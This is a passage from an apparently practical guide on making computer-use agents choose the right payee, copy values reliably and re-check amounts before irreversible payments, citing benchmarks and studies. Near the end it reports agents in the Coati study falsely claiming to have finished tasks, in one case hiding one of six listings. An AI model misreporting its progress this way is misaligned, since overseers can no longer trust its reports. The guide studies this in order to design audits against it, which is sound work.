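Giving the agent a list of candidates made no difference while it still had to act. Allowing it to stop eliminated the wrong actions, but also many right ones. Only 8.3% of the runs involved a request with no single right target, yet the method that compared candidates stopped in 68.3%. Compared with acting directly, it avoided 78 wrong actions and lost 127 right ones.

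Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that neither method asked unnecessarily, but their measure counts only questions about requests with one plausible match. It leaves out cases where the agent could have found the right target among several by looking more closely.

Their agents also didn't calculate calibrated scores. The researchers applied the rule by prompting the model to compare the candidates. A firm that asked a model for numerical scores might get numbers as unreliable as the certainty ratings in Alqurnawi and colleagues' study. It seems safer to have the agent list the known facts about the intended company and check which candidates each fact rules out.

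### Long lists of similar entries

The problem grows when a task covers several entries at once. *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces DataScope, a test for agents that operate phone apps through the screen. The agent has to act on every entry that meets the user's conditions and leave similar entries alone. One task is to text two given phone numbers and every starred contact.

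DataScope has 32 kinds of task, each at three levels of difficulty. There are 1.39 similar but wrong entries for every right one at the easiest level and 3.22 at the hardest. An agent that used GPT-5.2 for planning completed six of the 32 tasks (18.8%) at the easiest level, two (6.2%) at the middle level and one (3.1%) at the hardest.

The number of right entries also rises with each level, which makes the tasks longer, so this drop doesn't show that the agent confused similar entries more often. Liu and colleagues sorted the failures of another agent, MAI-UI-8B, and found that it got stuck in a loop in 40.9% of them. In one case it identified the right contact but kept repeating the same steps to add it. Their breakdown has no category for choosing the wrong entry.

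To help agents keep track of their progress, Liu and colleagues gave them a structured memory that marks each entry as remaining, finished or skipped. In one comparison, an agent had to delete three expenses from a list of similar ones. With plain notes, it kept returning to parts of the list it had already covered and reached the 100-step limit before finishing, but it finished in 31 steps with the structured memory.

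The same kind of record would suit an agent that pays several bills in one session. The agent would mark Marlow Joinery's bill as finished after paying it, which makes a second payment less likely, and mark Marlow Joiners' bill as skipped because the user hadn't asked to pay it. But the memory doesn't solve the problem of hard tasks. The researchers' own trained agent also completed only one of the 32 tasks at the hardest level.

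Their partial score needs care too. It counts right actions (TP), wrong actions (FP) and missed actions (FN):

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose the user asks for three bills to be paid, and the agent pays two of them but pays Marlow Joiners instead of the third. If each payment counts as one action, the score is 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 1), or about 0.67. That may be a fair measure of progress, but the firm has still paid a company by mistake.

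### A procedure for choosing the entry

Before it opens the list, the agent should write down what it knows about the entry it wants. For the Marlow payment, the user's instruction and the invoice supply the company's full name, the amount, the due date, the address and the account number. Without these facts, the agent can see that two entries differ but can't tell which is right.

1. **List every candidate.** The agent searches for "Marlow" rather than the full name, because a search for "Marlow Joinery" would hide the similar company. It also clears any filters and scrolls to the end of the results.
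2. **Find a second attribute that separates them.** This could be the full address, the last digits of the account number or a date. If the list doesn't show one, the agent opens each record.
3. **Select the entry by its contents.** The agent clicks on the row that contains the matching details, whatever its position.
4. **Confirm the identity on the detail page.** The agent reads the full name and the second attribute there, then compares them with its notes from the invoice.

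Suppose both bills are due on the same day and the list shortens both names. After opening the two records, the agent has these facts (the addresses and account numbers are invented, like the rest of the example):

| | Invoice to be paid | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the list | Marlow Joinery Ltd | Marlow Joi… | Marlow Joi… |
| Amount | £1,480.00 | £1,430.00 | £1,480.00 |
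| Due date | 6 February 2027 | 6 February 2027 | 6 February 2027 |
| Address | 4 Quarry Road, Leeds | 19 Dock Street, Hull | 4 Quarry Road, Leeds |
| Account ending | 6620 | 1904 | 6620 |

The shortened name and the due date fit both candidates. The amounts differ, but only by one digit, so a single misreading of the invoice would make the amount match the wrong company.

The account endings differ in every digit and the addresses have little in common, so a single misread character is unlikely to make candidate A match on either. The agent therefore selects candidate B and opens its detail page, which shows the full name, Marlow Joinery Ltd, and the same address and account ending as the invoice.

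This check works better on the detail page than in the list because the detail page describes only one company. The agent can also notice there if its click landed one row too high. But it has to compare the page with the invoice, not with the row it meant to click. If it checks the page only for "Marlow" and the amount it saw in the list, it will accept Marlow Joiners' page.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri recommend recording the evidence for each choice. One line is enough here: "Chose Marlow Joinery Ltd because the address and account ending match the invoice; rejected Marlow Joiners Ltd because neither does." If the payment turns out to be wrong, the firm can see which comparison failed.

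The agent may have to go through the procedure twice, because it chooses a bill in the accounting program and then a saved payee at the bank, and both lists may contain both companies. An agent that chooses the right bill can still wrongly select Marlow Joiners in the bank's list.

The procedure also can't correct for starting with the wrong invoice. If the agent took its notes from Marlow Joiners' invoice by mistake, every later comparison would point to Marlow Joiners. The agent should first check that the invoice matches the user's own words, such as "the 8 doors".

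### When to ask the user

The agent should look for a separating fact before it asks, since many apparent ties disappear once it opens the records.

| What the agent finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| One candidate fits every known fact, and a clear fact rules out each of the others | Continue |
| Two candidates fit everything the agent knows | Ask |
| The name fits one candidate and the amount fits another | Read both values again, then ask if they still conflict |
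| Only one candidate appears, but a known fact doesn't fit it | Search more widely, then ask |
| The separating detail is hidden or illegible | Open the record or zoom in, then ask if it is still missing |

When the name and the amount conflict, the agent should ask the user, even if one candidate seems much more likely. The user may have written "Marlow Joinery, £1,430" because the supplier agreed to a discount, or because they confused the two bills. The agent can't tell which from the list.

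Suresh Babu and Indukuri recommend a short, specific question that includes the details separating the candidates. The agent could ask whether the user means the £1,480.00 bill for the doors from Marlow Joinery Ltd in Leeds or the £1,430.00 bill from Marlow Joiners Ltd in Hull. "Shall I pay the Marlow bill?" is a poor question because the user can answer yes without knowing there are two.

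## Carrying a value from the screen into a form

Once the agent has found the right bill, it has to transfer the account number, amount and due date to the bank's form. It can retype them or copy them, and copying is usually safer.

### Retyping and copying

To retype an account number, the model reads the digits from the screenshot and writes them out. If it writes them in its notes first, it writes them twice, and each time it could drop or swap a digit. If the agent copies and pastes the number instead, the computer transfers the stored characters. The model only chooses what to select and where to paste it, so it can't change an 8 to a 3.

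Copying helps most with random strings, such as Bitcoin addresses and API keys (passwords that one program uses to identify itself to another). The model can't use the surrounding characters to work out a faint one, as it can in a name like "Marlow Joinery". These strings are also long. If a model reads each character correctly 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, it will misread about one in 30 Bitcoin addresses of 34 characters (1 − 0.999³⁴ ≈ 3.3%). Long runs of one digit are even harder to read because the model also has to count the digits.

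OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025) reports that Operator, the company's early web agent, almost always read API keys and Bitcoin addresses off the screen instead of copying them, and made OCR mistakes as a result. In another test, it had to report the first 60 letters of a genetic sequence from a public archive. It reached the right page in all ten runs but never gave the right answer. OpenAI attributes this to errors in reading or counting the letters, without separating the two. Copying would have prevented only the reading errors.

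In an example from its launch announcement, OpenAI told the agent to prefer copying and pasting if it was worried about typos. *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of computer-use agents, reproduces the same advice from the standard OSWorld prompt for the developer version of the model. But the advice has the same weakness as zooming only when text looks unclear, because a model seldom detects its own misreadings.

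### How current agents handle long strings

Newer models still make mistakes with long strings. *Render Before Reading* (2026) measured how accurately Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi-K2.6 transcribed pictures of pages from agent tests. All three transcribed the sampled telecom pages perfectly. On other pages, many of the errors were in long runs of digits, where the models repeated a sequence, miscounted zeros or swapped digits. Word accuracy, like character error rate, can hide such errors. The test didn't include the strongest current models.

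The bigger change since Operator is that many agents no longer have to read everything from a picture. They now have several ways to move a value:

| Method | What the model does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the screenshot, then type | Works out the characters from pixels and writes them | A misreading, or a slip in writing |
| Get the page's text, then fill in the field | Receives the exact characters and writes them | A slip in writing |
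| Select, copy and paste | Chooses what to select and where to paste it | Part of the value is missing, or it goes into the wrong field |
| Run a script that moves the value | Tells the script where to find the value and where to put it | The script takes the wrong value |

Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for developers, describes the second method. Claude can request a web page as text and set the contents of a form field directly. It still has to write the value in its request, but it doesn't have to recognise blurred digits. If a page draws its contents as a picture or shows a remote desktop, Claude has to use screenshots.

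Anthropic's desktop tool has no separate clipboard action, although Claude can press the usual copy and paste shortcuts. In Claude Code, clipboard access is an extra permission that the user approves for each session. If the user refuses, the agent may have to retype the values.

OpenAI recommends letting GPT-6 Astra operate the computer by writing code, in which variables can persist from one step to the next. In a browser, a script could store the account number from an online invoice and enter it in the bank's form many steps later, without the model writing any of the digits. This seems the safest method for long strings, but the invoice must contain text the script can read. A scanned invoice is an image, so a model or an OCR program has to read it first.

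None of these guides includes data on how often current models copy values without being told to. *OS-Omni* tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on long tasks, but its desktop prompts forbid clipboard automation, so its results can't show this either. A firm should therefore state in the agent's standing instructions that it must copy every account number, email address and reference it can select, and type only the rest.

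Copying can also go wrong. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a test of agents on office work, describes an agent that tried to move data from Excel to Word but failed to switch windows and pasted the data back into the spreadsheet. In some programs, double-clicking micheal@marlowjoinery.example selects only "micheal". If the copy command fails, the clipboard still holds its previous contents, which might be another supplier's account number.

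### Right characters, wrong meaning

Copying preserves the characters but doesn't tell the agent what they mean. These are common cases in which one piece of text has two plausible meanings:

| On the screen | Possible meanings | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 06/02/2027 | 6 February or 2 June | Another date on the document with a day above 12, or the payment terms |
| 1.480 | 1,480 in Germany, just under one and a half in Britain | Another number on the document, such as 1.480,00, or the quantity times the unit price |
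| $1,480 | US, Canadian or Australian dollars | A code such as CAD; the supplier's address is only a clue |
| 5 pm on Friday | 5 pm for the sender or for the user | The stated time zone, or the place where the deadline applies |
| £185.00 | The price of one door or of the whole order | The column heading, and the quantity times the unit price |
| Quantity: 8 | 8 items or 8 packs | The pack size on the product page |

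Suppose the Marlow invoice is dated 07/01/2027, asks for payment within 30 days, and gives the due date as 06/02/2027. Thirty days after 7 January is 6 February, which matches the due date. In the American order, the invoice would be dated 1 July and due on 2 June, before it was sent. The agent can therefore rule out the American order without asking the user.

The agent then has to enter the date in the form's format, which may differ from the invoice's. It can avoid confusing the day with the month by choosing the date from a calendar, or by checking that the form displays the month by name.

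Amounts may need converting too. If the agent pastes "1.480,00" from a German invoice into a British form, the form may reject it or take it as £1.48. So the agent should copy identifiers exactly, but work out what an amount means before entering it. Most British forms accept 1480.00, without a thousands separator.

Time zones can cause errors even when the agent has read the time correctly. In February, a 5 pm deadline in New York falls at 10 pm in London. The agent's virtual computer may also use a different time zone from the user's, so a reminder set for 5 pm can go off at the wrong hour. The agent should write the time zone next to the time in its notes and check which zone the calendar uses.

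When a shop sells an item in packs, the agent has to divide the number needed by the pack size. If the firm needs 24 hinges and the shop sells them in packs of 3, the right quantity is 8. Entering 24 would order 72 hinges.

If the document doesn't make the meaning clear, the agent should ask. Users can also prevent some of these errors by being specific. In a small trial, OpenAI asked Operator to find a concert hall for a whole day. Operator succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts when the prompt gave start and end times, but in only 3 of 10 when the prompt gave just the start time. The more successful prompt also suggested using the site's filters, so the end time may not fully explain the difference.

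### Fields that change what the agent entered

Software between the model and the screen sometimes changes the value an agent sends to a form. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a project that measures the speed of computer-use agents, sent predefined input to virtual computers and recorded what arrived. A "<" arrived as ">", and capitals became lower case after the software failed to turn on Caps Lock. Accented letters disappeared, which would turn a payee called José into "Jos". The researchers fixed these errors in their own system, but other systems may have similar ones. In *WindowsWorld*, a Chinese keyboard setting intercepted an agent's keystrokes and corrupted the text.

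Forms also change values by design:

- **Autocompletion:** The agent types "mich" and presses Enter, and the mail program fills in Michael's address instead of Micheal's.
- **Defaults:** The quantity box already contains a 1. If the agent types 8 without clearing the box, it orders 18 doors.
- **Saved payees:** The bank fills in the account number it has on record for Marlow Joinery, which may be out of date if the supplier has since changed banks. (Choosing between two similar payees is a separate problem, covered in the previous section.)
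- **Rounding and formatting:** A box that accepts only whole pounds turns £1,480.50 into £1,481 or £1,480. Some payment apps fill the amount from the pence upwards, so typing 1480 gives £14.80.

In OpenAI's tests, Operator emailed the wrong person, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food. OpenAI doesn't give the causes. The agent may have misread the screen, but autocompletion or a default value could have produced the same errors.

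The agent should therefore check the value that appears in the form after entry. It should first click outside the field, because many forms complete or reformat a value only then. It should then read the whole form, including the fields it didn't touch. A payment date that defaults to today, or a currency left over from the last transfer, can be wrong even if the agent typed everything correctly.

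On a web page, a program can often read a field's contents as text and compare them with the right value. In a simple example from OpenAI's current guide, a model has to create a visitor badge for someone called Mira. The application blocks the model from typing any other name and checks the text on the finished badge before reporting success. A firm could do the same with payments if it can export the account number and amount from its accounting software, so that the comparison doesn't depend on the model's reading. Some account numbers also contain a check digit, which can reveal a mistyped number even without a correct copy to compare it with.

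People are less reliable at comparing long strings. In *Usable String Matching by Humans through Overlaid Presentation* (2026), 178 people judged whether pairs of strings were identical. Laying one string over the other made the comparison much faster, and more accurate for long strings, but the average error rate was still at least 4%. Some differences were chosen to be hard to spot, so the rate may be lower for ordinary typing errors. Even so, human comparison is too error-prone to rely on for an account number if a program can do it.

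### Values held over many steps

An agent that reads the invoice at step 5 may no longer have the screenshot when it fills in the bank's form at step 40. Anthropic suggests saving space in long tasks by deleting old screenshots every 25 turns and keeping the last three. It advises against having the application do this with Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models, because removing a screenshot also invalidates the thinking Claude produced after it. An amount that Claude mentioned only in its thinking could disappear too. It is safer to keep the values in a file, or in a record that the application stores and sends back to the model.

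Recent tests suggest that agents often lose information, but don't measure how often agents misremember an amount or account number. *OS-Omni* lists forgetting copied values among the typical failures of its agents, without giving a count. Its agents could see only their three most recent steps, on tasks that took people an average of 67.5 steps, so the failures may be due as much to the setup as to the models.

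In *MemGUI-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 11 phone agents on 128 tasks, most of which required carrying information from one app to another. Even the two agents with the best memory correctly recalled and used only about 39% of the facts they needed. "Memory hallucination" accounted for 58.9% of non-timeout failures on average across the agents. But this label also covers agents that lose track of the task itself, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents alter a value.

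The agent M3A, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 32.8% of the tasks with its usual short notes and 51.6% when it could use the full conversation history. Newer models would probably do better in both conditions.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues call moving information between apps the main memory problem, because success fell as tasks involved more apps. Their figures only partly support this. M3A's success rate dropped from 46.4% on one-app tasks to 30.0% on four-app tasks, but the share of facts it retained rose from 31.7% to 37.5%, so something other than forgetting probably made the longer tasks harder for this agent. Only ten tasks used four apps, so neither change is very certain.

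Summaries can leave out details that a form needs. In one *MemU-Bench* (2026) case, an agent's summary of its earlier work omitted the exact times in a schedule. The agent had to search the app again and came back with a wrong time. Another agent, which had recorded the exact times, completed the task from its notes. *MemU-Bench* uses this case to illustrate its own memory system, so the case shows how the error happens but not how common it is.

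For each value, the agent should record the exact text, what it means, where it came from and how the agent obtained it:

| Value | Exact text | Meaning | Source | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | £1,480.00 | 1480.00 British pounds | Invoice, line labelled "Total due" | Read from a zoomed picture |
| Due date | 06/02/2027 | 6 February 2027 | Invoice, top right; 30 days after the invoice date | Read from a zoomed picture |
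| Account number | All the digits, ending 6620 | Marlow Joinery's account | Invoice, payment details | Copied as text |

The agent can use the source to recheck a value it later doubts. The last column shows which values the model could have misread. When the agent shortens its notes, it should keep these rows word for word, because a summary such as "about £1,500, due in early February" is no use for filling in a payment form.

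## Re-reading the values before an irreversible step

The agent's notes record where each value came from, so it can return to the source and read the value again before it pays. This check takes little effort, but it catches fewer misreadings than one might expect, because an agent that misreads a value once tends to misread it again.

### The procedure

Suppose the agent has filled in the bank's form for Marlow Joinery and only has to click Pay.

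1. Stop before the final click. The application should enforce this by refusing any click on Pay until the check has passed. Otherwise the agent could send the click in the same batch as the typing.
2. Capture the invoice and the form again. The form alone would only repeat a misread amount.
3. Read each value without showing the model its earlier answer. The application sends a new request that contains only the picture and a question, such as "What amount is on the line labelled Total due? Copy it exactly, or answer 'unreadable'." The request leaves out the agent's notes and history.
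4. Compare the exact strings. An ordinary program should do this, not the model. Two readings of the invoice should match in every character. Before comparing the invoice with the form, the program converts both to one format, since the form may show 1480.00.
5. Halt on any difference. The agent shouldn't pay, and it shouldn't pick the reading that seems likelier. It can zoom in and read once more, but if the readings still conflict, it should show them to the user.

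The invoice in these examples says £1,480.00:

| What happened | First reading | Second reading | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misread the invoice once | £1,430.00 | £1,480.00 | 1430.00 | Halts |
| The agent swapped two digits while typing | £1,480.00 | £1,480.00 | 1840.00 | Halts |
| The model misread only the second time | £1,480.00 | £1,430.00 | 1480.00 | Halts needlessly |
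| The model misread the invoice the same way twice | £1,430.00 | £1,430.00 | 1430.00 | Pays £50 too little |

As in the firm's reading test, only an exact match should count. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus Entropy*, compare the transcripts of different models with a similarity score:

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

On this score, £1,430.00 and £1,480.00 have a similarity of 0.89, which a threshold that works well for whole pages could easily accept.

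### How many misreadings get through

Suppose the agent misreads 100 of 10,000 values, an error rate of 1%. If errors in the second reading were independent and equally frequent, the agent would misread about one of those 100 values again. It would read the other 99 correctly, and the program would detect that the two readings differ.

But in Xu and Wang's study of simulated phone apps, about 73% of misread elements were misread again in another run, and when the model got the same text wrong twice, it wrote the same wrong text 99% of the time. With those rates, the number of undetected errors is

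100 × 0.73 × 0.99 ≈ 72.

| Per 10,000 values | Independent errors | Recurring errors |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the first time | 100 | 100 |
| Caught by the second reading | 99 | 28 |
| Undetected | 1 | 72 |
| False alarms | 99 | 27 |

(The false alarms are values that the model read correctly at first and misread the second time, assuming that it misreads 1% of values each time.)

For payments that depend on five values, the check would reduce the share with an undetected wrong value from about 4.9% to 3.5%. If errors were independent, the share would fall to 0.05%.

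This is only an illustration. The 73% also counts elements that the model missed, and those made up most of its errors. If the model misses an amount twice, it returns no amount, which should stop the payment. Both figures come from one small model in simulated apps. At the 58% recurrence rate from real Android apps, about 57 errors would go undetected. A firm can replace these numbers with its own by running its test screens through the agent twice.

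Adding randomness to the model's output doesn't correct most misreadings. Xu and Wang raised the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words, from 0 to 0.7. The model still misread 84.6% of the elements it had misread at 0.

### Making the second reading more independent

A second reading is more useful if it comes from a reader with different weaknesses. The options differ in which errors they are likely to avoid:

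| Second reader | Errors it may avoid | Errors it may repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The same model with a zoomed crop | Small or blurred digits | "Michael" for a clearly printed "Micheal" |
| A different vision-language model | Errors peculiar to one model | Faint digits, rare names |
| Traditional OCR | Rewriting | Faint or look-alike characters |
| Text from the page's code | All misreadings of characters | Values that are wrong or stale on the page itself |

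Zooming in on a value to re-read it should help if the first picture was blurred, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how many repeated misreadings this removes. The nearest evidence is discouraging, since a larger model in Xu and Wang's study made slightly more errors on full-size screenshots than on half-size ones. However, that experiment didn't test crops of a single value. If the agent already zoomed in for its first reading, zooming in on the same region again gives it almost the same picture, so the second reading is hardly independent of the first.

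Re-reading the values with a different model may expose a mistake, since Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to agree when they read a text correctly and differ when they misread it. They combined the outputs of 24 models in every possible group of three, four or five on OCRBench, a text-recognition test scored out of 1,000. On average, groups of three beat their best member by 4.2 points and groups of five by 17.8. Groups of three beat their best member in 66% of cases, and groups of five in 91%.

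The same study has mixed results for repeated runs of one model. Combining three runs with some randomness improved accuracy by 2.1% on average in one experiment. In another, voting among three runs scored 828 on average, compared with 852 for single models. All these figures describe the accuracy of a combined answer, so they don't show how many wrong amounts would be exposed by disagreement between readings.

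Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Legal questions are a poor stand-in for screen reading because a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, although a faint 8 doesn't have many plausible alternatives either. Voting also differs from halting on disagreement. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. Requiring agreement would have been much safer than voting, but it would have caused many more halts.

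The second model should also read the picture itself instead of relying on the same extracted text as the first. The ten agents that Tambi and colleagues tested on Treasury records mostly relied on text from one OCR service, so their readings weren't independent.

Traditional OCR programs didn't rewrite scrambled words in tests by Lee and colleagues, so they could reveal that an agent had changed "Micheal" to "Michael". But they made considerably more errors than vision-language models on the microfilm scans used by Gardella and colleagues, so poor images would probably cause more false alarms.

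The phone agent in *Coati* uses OCR to supplement its vision-language model. On 14 test screens, this raised the share of elements with exactly correct text from 49.2% to 57.6% and made no element worse. An earlier version let OCR replace the model's text, which spoiled some correct readings, such as changing "1.3M subscribers" to "3M sul". The final version uses OCR only to fill in text the model left out, so its gain doesn't show how many misread amounts OCR would catch. The earlier version's errors suggest that when OCR and the model disagree, the agent should halt the payment rather than change the amount.

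If a program can get the amount as characters from the page's code, there are no pixels to misread. This method has the largest measured benefit, although the measurement covers whole tasks. Xu and Wang's agent completed about twice as many tasks with correct text lists as with lists a model had read from screenshots, though part of that gap came from the order of the elements.

Page text can also be incomplete. *Coati* reports that its agent's own on-screen overlay made Android mark almost everything beneath it as invisible, which left only 2 of 63 elements in the structured text. A fix raised that to 62. For the Marlow payment, the firm might have to read a scanned invoice with OCR or another model, and read the bank's form from the page's text.

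### Why "is this correct?" is a weaker question

Showing the model the invoice and asking "Is £1,430.00 the correct total?" is simpler than asking for a fresh reading, but it is a worse check, likely for two reasons. If the amount is wrong, including it in the question may bias the model toward it. The model can also answer yes without working out each digit, whereas a fresh reading requires it to write them all.

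Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 real PDF pages, whose transcripts people had graded for accuracy. In the first, a model saw the page and the transcript and judged the transcript's quality. In the second, the same model made its own transcript of the page, and a program compared it with the graded one. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how well each method sorted the transcripts into the human graders' quality bands.

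| Model | Judging the transcript | Reading the page afresh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 36.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 39.8 | 51.0 |

Fresh reading scored higher than judging with all three models, but its advantage came from transcripts with obvious faults. On nearly perfect transcripts, GPT-4o scored 72.1 as a judge and 57.3 as a reader. A page with one wrong digit would probably count as nearly perfect, so the result doesn't prove that fresh reading is better at catching such an error on a long page. A payment check avoids part of this problem because it compares one short value at a time. The models tested are also old now.

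Models that review an agent's work show a similar tendency to approve it. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha et al., 2025) tested models from more than 13 families as reviewers of web, desktop and robot tasks. Some detected only 50% of failures, and asking them to choose only between success and failure made the bias worse. Reviewers also approved flawed work by agents built on other models, so a firm can't remove the bias just by putting the same yes-or-no question to a different model.

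Andrade and colleagues improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points by having the reviewer describe a successful result before it saw the agent's work, then judge the work against that description. Reading an on-screen amount before seeing the agent's version follows the same principle, though their experiments covered whole tasks rather than single values.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the problem of a misread character in *OCR-EDR*. They gave models 900 real OCR outputs, 443 of which contained errors. Half of the outputs were formulas, and each came with the original image and a picture of the output as displayed.

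| Model | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.8% |
| DocEDR, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained for this task | 94.8% |

InternVL3.5-8B accepted almost every output, and its published scores imply that it caught only 17 of the 443 faulty ones. Qwen3.5-9B missed 27% of the errors in which a character or symbol was wrong, while DocEDR missed 4%. A model trained to give verdicts can therefore be reliable, but an ordinary model's approval is weak evidence.

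Zhao and colleagues also tested letting a model correct the text. Qwen3.5-9B altered about 16% of the outputs that were already right. This is a good reason for the payment check to stop and ask instead of letting the model repair the amount.

An agent's training can make it worse at noticing failures. In *GUI-Reflection*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed models the screen before and after an action and asked whether the action had achieved its purpose. InternVL2.5-8B recognised 51% of the failures. After ordinary training on app screens, it recognised only 22%, but adding exercises in checking and undoing actions raised this to 94%. GPT-4o scored 93% without that training, so not every model has this weakness. These failures usually changed the whole screen, though, and a single wrong digit is much harder to see.

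### Using doubt as a trigger

An agent could save time by re-reading only the values it is unsure about, but reliable signs of doubt are hard to find. Consistency across repeated readings doesn't show that a value is correct, because a model may misread £1,480.00 as £1,430.00 every time.

Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, looked for signs of uncertainty in the model's internal vectors. For each layer, they averaged these vectors over the words of the model's answer and trained a small classifier to predict whether the answer was right. They then kept the five classifiers that did best on separate validation questions. If a majority of the five predicted an error, the model would withhold its answer.

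They tested this on two openly available models, using four sets of questions about text in documents, charts, street scenes and videos. The table shows how often each method made the right decision, meaning it let a correct answer through or withheld a wrong one.

| Sign of doubt | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rating from 1 to 5 | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| The probability it gave to its words | 66.9% | 66.0% |
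| Agreement among several answers | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| A model trained to answer "Is this answer correct?" | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Classifiers on the internal vectors | 75.0% | 72.7% |

The classifiers beat the best alternative by 2.8 points for Qwen and 1.3 for Gemma. In most of the collections, the signals were clearest in the middle layers and weakened towards the output, which may explain why a model's stated confidence is a poor guide.

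The method isn't accurate enough to approve payments. On the broadest collection, Qwen answered about 42% of the questions correctly when it answered them all. Among the answers that the classifiers let through, 78% were correct, so more than one in five was still wrong. (These questions are much harder than reading an invoice total.)

The classifiers' accuracy also depends on their training material. When Yao and colleagues trained Qwen's classifiers on charts, maps and web pages and tested them on the other three collections, the classifiers made the right decision only 53.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for checking whether answers agreed. Classifiers trained on the broadest collection were right 66.8% of the time, slightly better than the 63.1% for checking agreement. To use such classifiers, a firm would need varied examples from its own screens and access to the model's internals.

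An agent could also decide when to re-read based on its record on each part of the screen. Xu and Wang tried to predict which elements their model would misread next. Using only the error rates of similar elements, their predictor ranked a misread element as riskier than a correctly read one 82.7% of the time. Adding each element's own history raised this to 98.1%. But a new supplier's invoice has no such history, so it needs the full check.

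A system can also use disagreement between smaller models to decide when to call a stronger one. Zhang and colleagues sent an image to a stronger model only if several smaller ones disagreed about it, which happened for 7.3% of images. This raised their OCRBench score from 902 to 907.

All these signals are more useful for deciding when to add checks than for deciding when to skip them. For a payment, low confidence is a reason to use another reader or ask the user, but the agent should still do the second reading when confidence is high.

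### Coati's check before submission

Before the agent in *Coati* taps a button with a label such as "submit", "send", "confirm" or "pay", it has a fast model check whether the screen shows every value the task requires. If something is missing or wrong, the agent passes the step to a slower model and tells it what the problem is.

In one test, the agent had to order three copies of an item. It left the quantity at two, filled in the rest of the form and chose "Submit order". The fast model detected that the quantity was two instead of three. The slower model then added one copy, and the agent submitted the correct order.

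This agent had left a field unfinished, not misread anything, and the instruction gave the right number in plain text. An instruction like "Pay the Marlow Joinery invoice" contains no amount, so the same check would have nothing to compare with the £1,430.00 in the form, and the agent would also need to reread the invoice.

The fast model also judges the form as a whole, which is a weaker check. It would be safer to have the model list the values on the form and let a program compare them with the required ones. If the check itself fails, the agent submits the form anyway. That may be reasonable for a phone assistant, but a payment should wait until the check has succeeded.

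The paper describes this one successful catch but doesn't report how often the check works. It does give figures for a separate audit, done after the agent says it has finished. The audit compares the values in the task with the current screen and the last screen from each other app used. Without the audit, 9 of 112 claims to have finished were false (8.0%), compared with 16 of 299 (5.4%) with it. The difference is encouraging, but with so few false claims it could be due to chance.

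The audit rejected 61 claims, and the agent went on to complete 40 of those tasks. But the audit could check only what the screens showed. In one earlier run, an agent had to hide six listings marked "Sold". It hid one and claimed to have finished, and the audit accepted the claim because the other five were further down the page. In another run, the agent hid all six, but the audit rejected its claim three times because no single screen showed them all. A payment check can fail in the same way if the form is longer than the screen, so the agent needs to scroll through the whole form before it pays.

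### Which steps deserve a check

An agent should re-read on-screen values before a step that is hard to undo, but it only needs to re-read the values that could make that step go wrong.

| Step | What to read again |
|---|---|
| Opening a record or filling in a draft | Nothing, since the agent can still correct it |
| Scheduling a payment | Payee, account number, amount, currency and date |
| Paying a known supplier now | Payee, account number, amount and currency |
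| Paying a new account | The same, with a different reader for the account number |
| Placing an order | Product, quantity, pack size, total and delivery address |
| Sending an email | Every recipient's full address and the names of attachments |
| Deleting a record | Its name and reference number |

Button labels are an imperfect way to find irreversible steps. A button called "Continue" may send the money, and a paper-plane icon may have no label. If a firm uses the same bank page every day, it can specify exactly which button the application should block.

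The check costs little. For the Marlow payment, the agent might zoom in on five values on the invoice, at about 420 tokens each, and take one 1280×720 screenshot of the form, at 1,196 tokens. Together these use about 3,300 tokens, which cost 1.3 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens. The questions and answers add a little more.

A separate reading by a vision-language model takes a few seconds. In *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026), such models took about 2 seconds per image on a data-centre GPU, while the traditional program Tesseract took less than 0.1 seconds. At 2 seconds each, reading the six pictures one after another would take 12 seconds, or less if the application sends them together. On a recent phone with a suitable graphics chip, *Coati*'s OCR reads a whole screen in 40 to 85 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of texts,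 each about 1,000 characters long, in 0.16 seconds, so comparing the results takes almost no time.

Handling false alarms may cost more than the extra readings. If errors recur as often as in the earlier calculation, re-reading 10,000 values (2,000 payments) would produce 55 halts, 27 of them needless. The extra tokens would cost about $26, or less than a dollar for each of the 28 misreadings caught. Someone at the firm would also have to look at about one payment in 36. A more independent reader would catch more of the remaining 72 errors, but it would probably raise more false alarms too.

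## Checking values against the instruction, arithmetic and outside records

A second reading often repeats the first one's mistake because both start from the same screen.

A check can catch a misreading by comparing it with a fact that reached the agent's software some other way. If the user typed "pay Marlow Joinery £1,480.00", the application already has the amount as characters and can compare it with the form, even if the model repeatedly misreads the invoice. The bank has its own record of who owns an account. The invoice also contains partly independent evidence, because it lists the number of doors and the price of each separately from the total.

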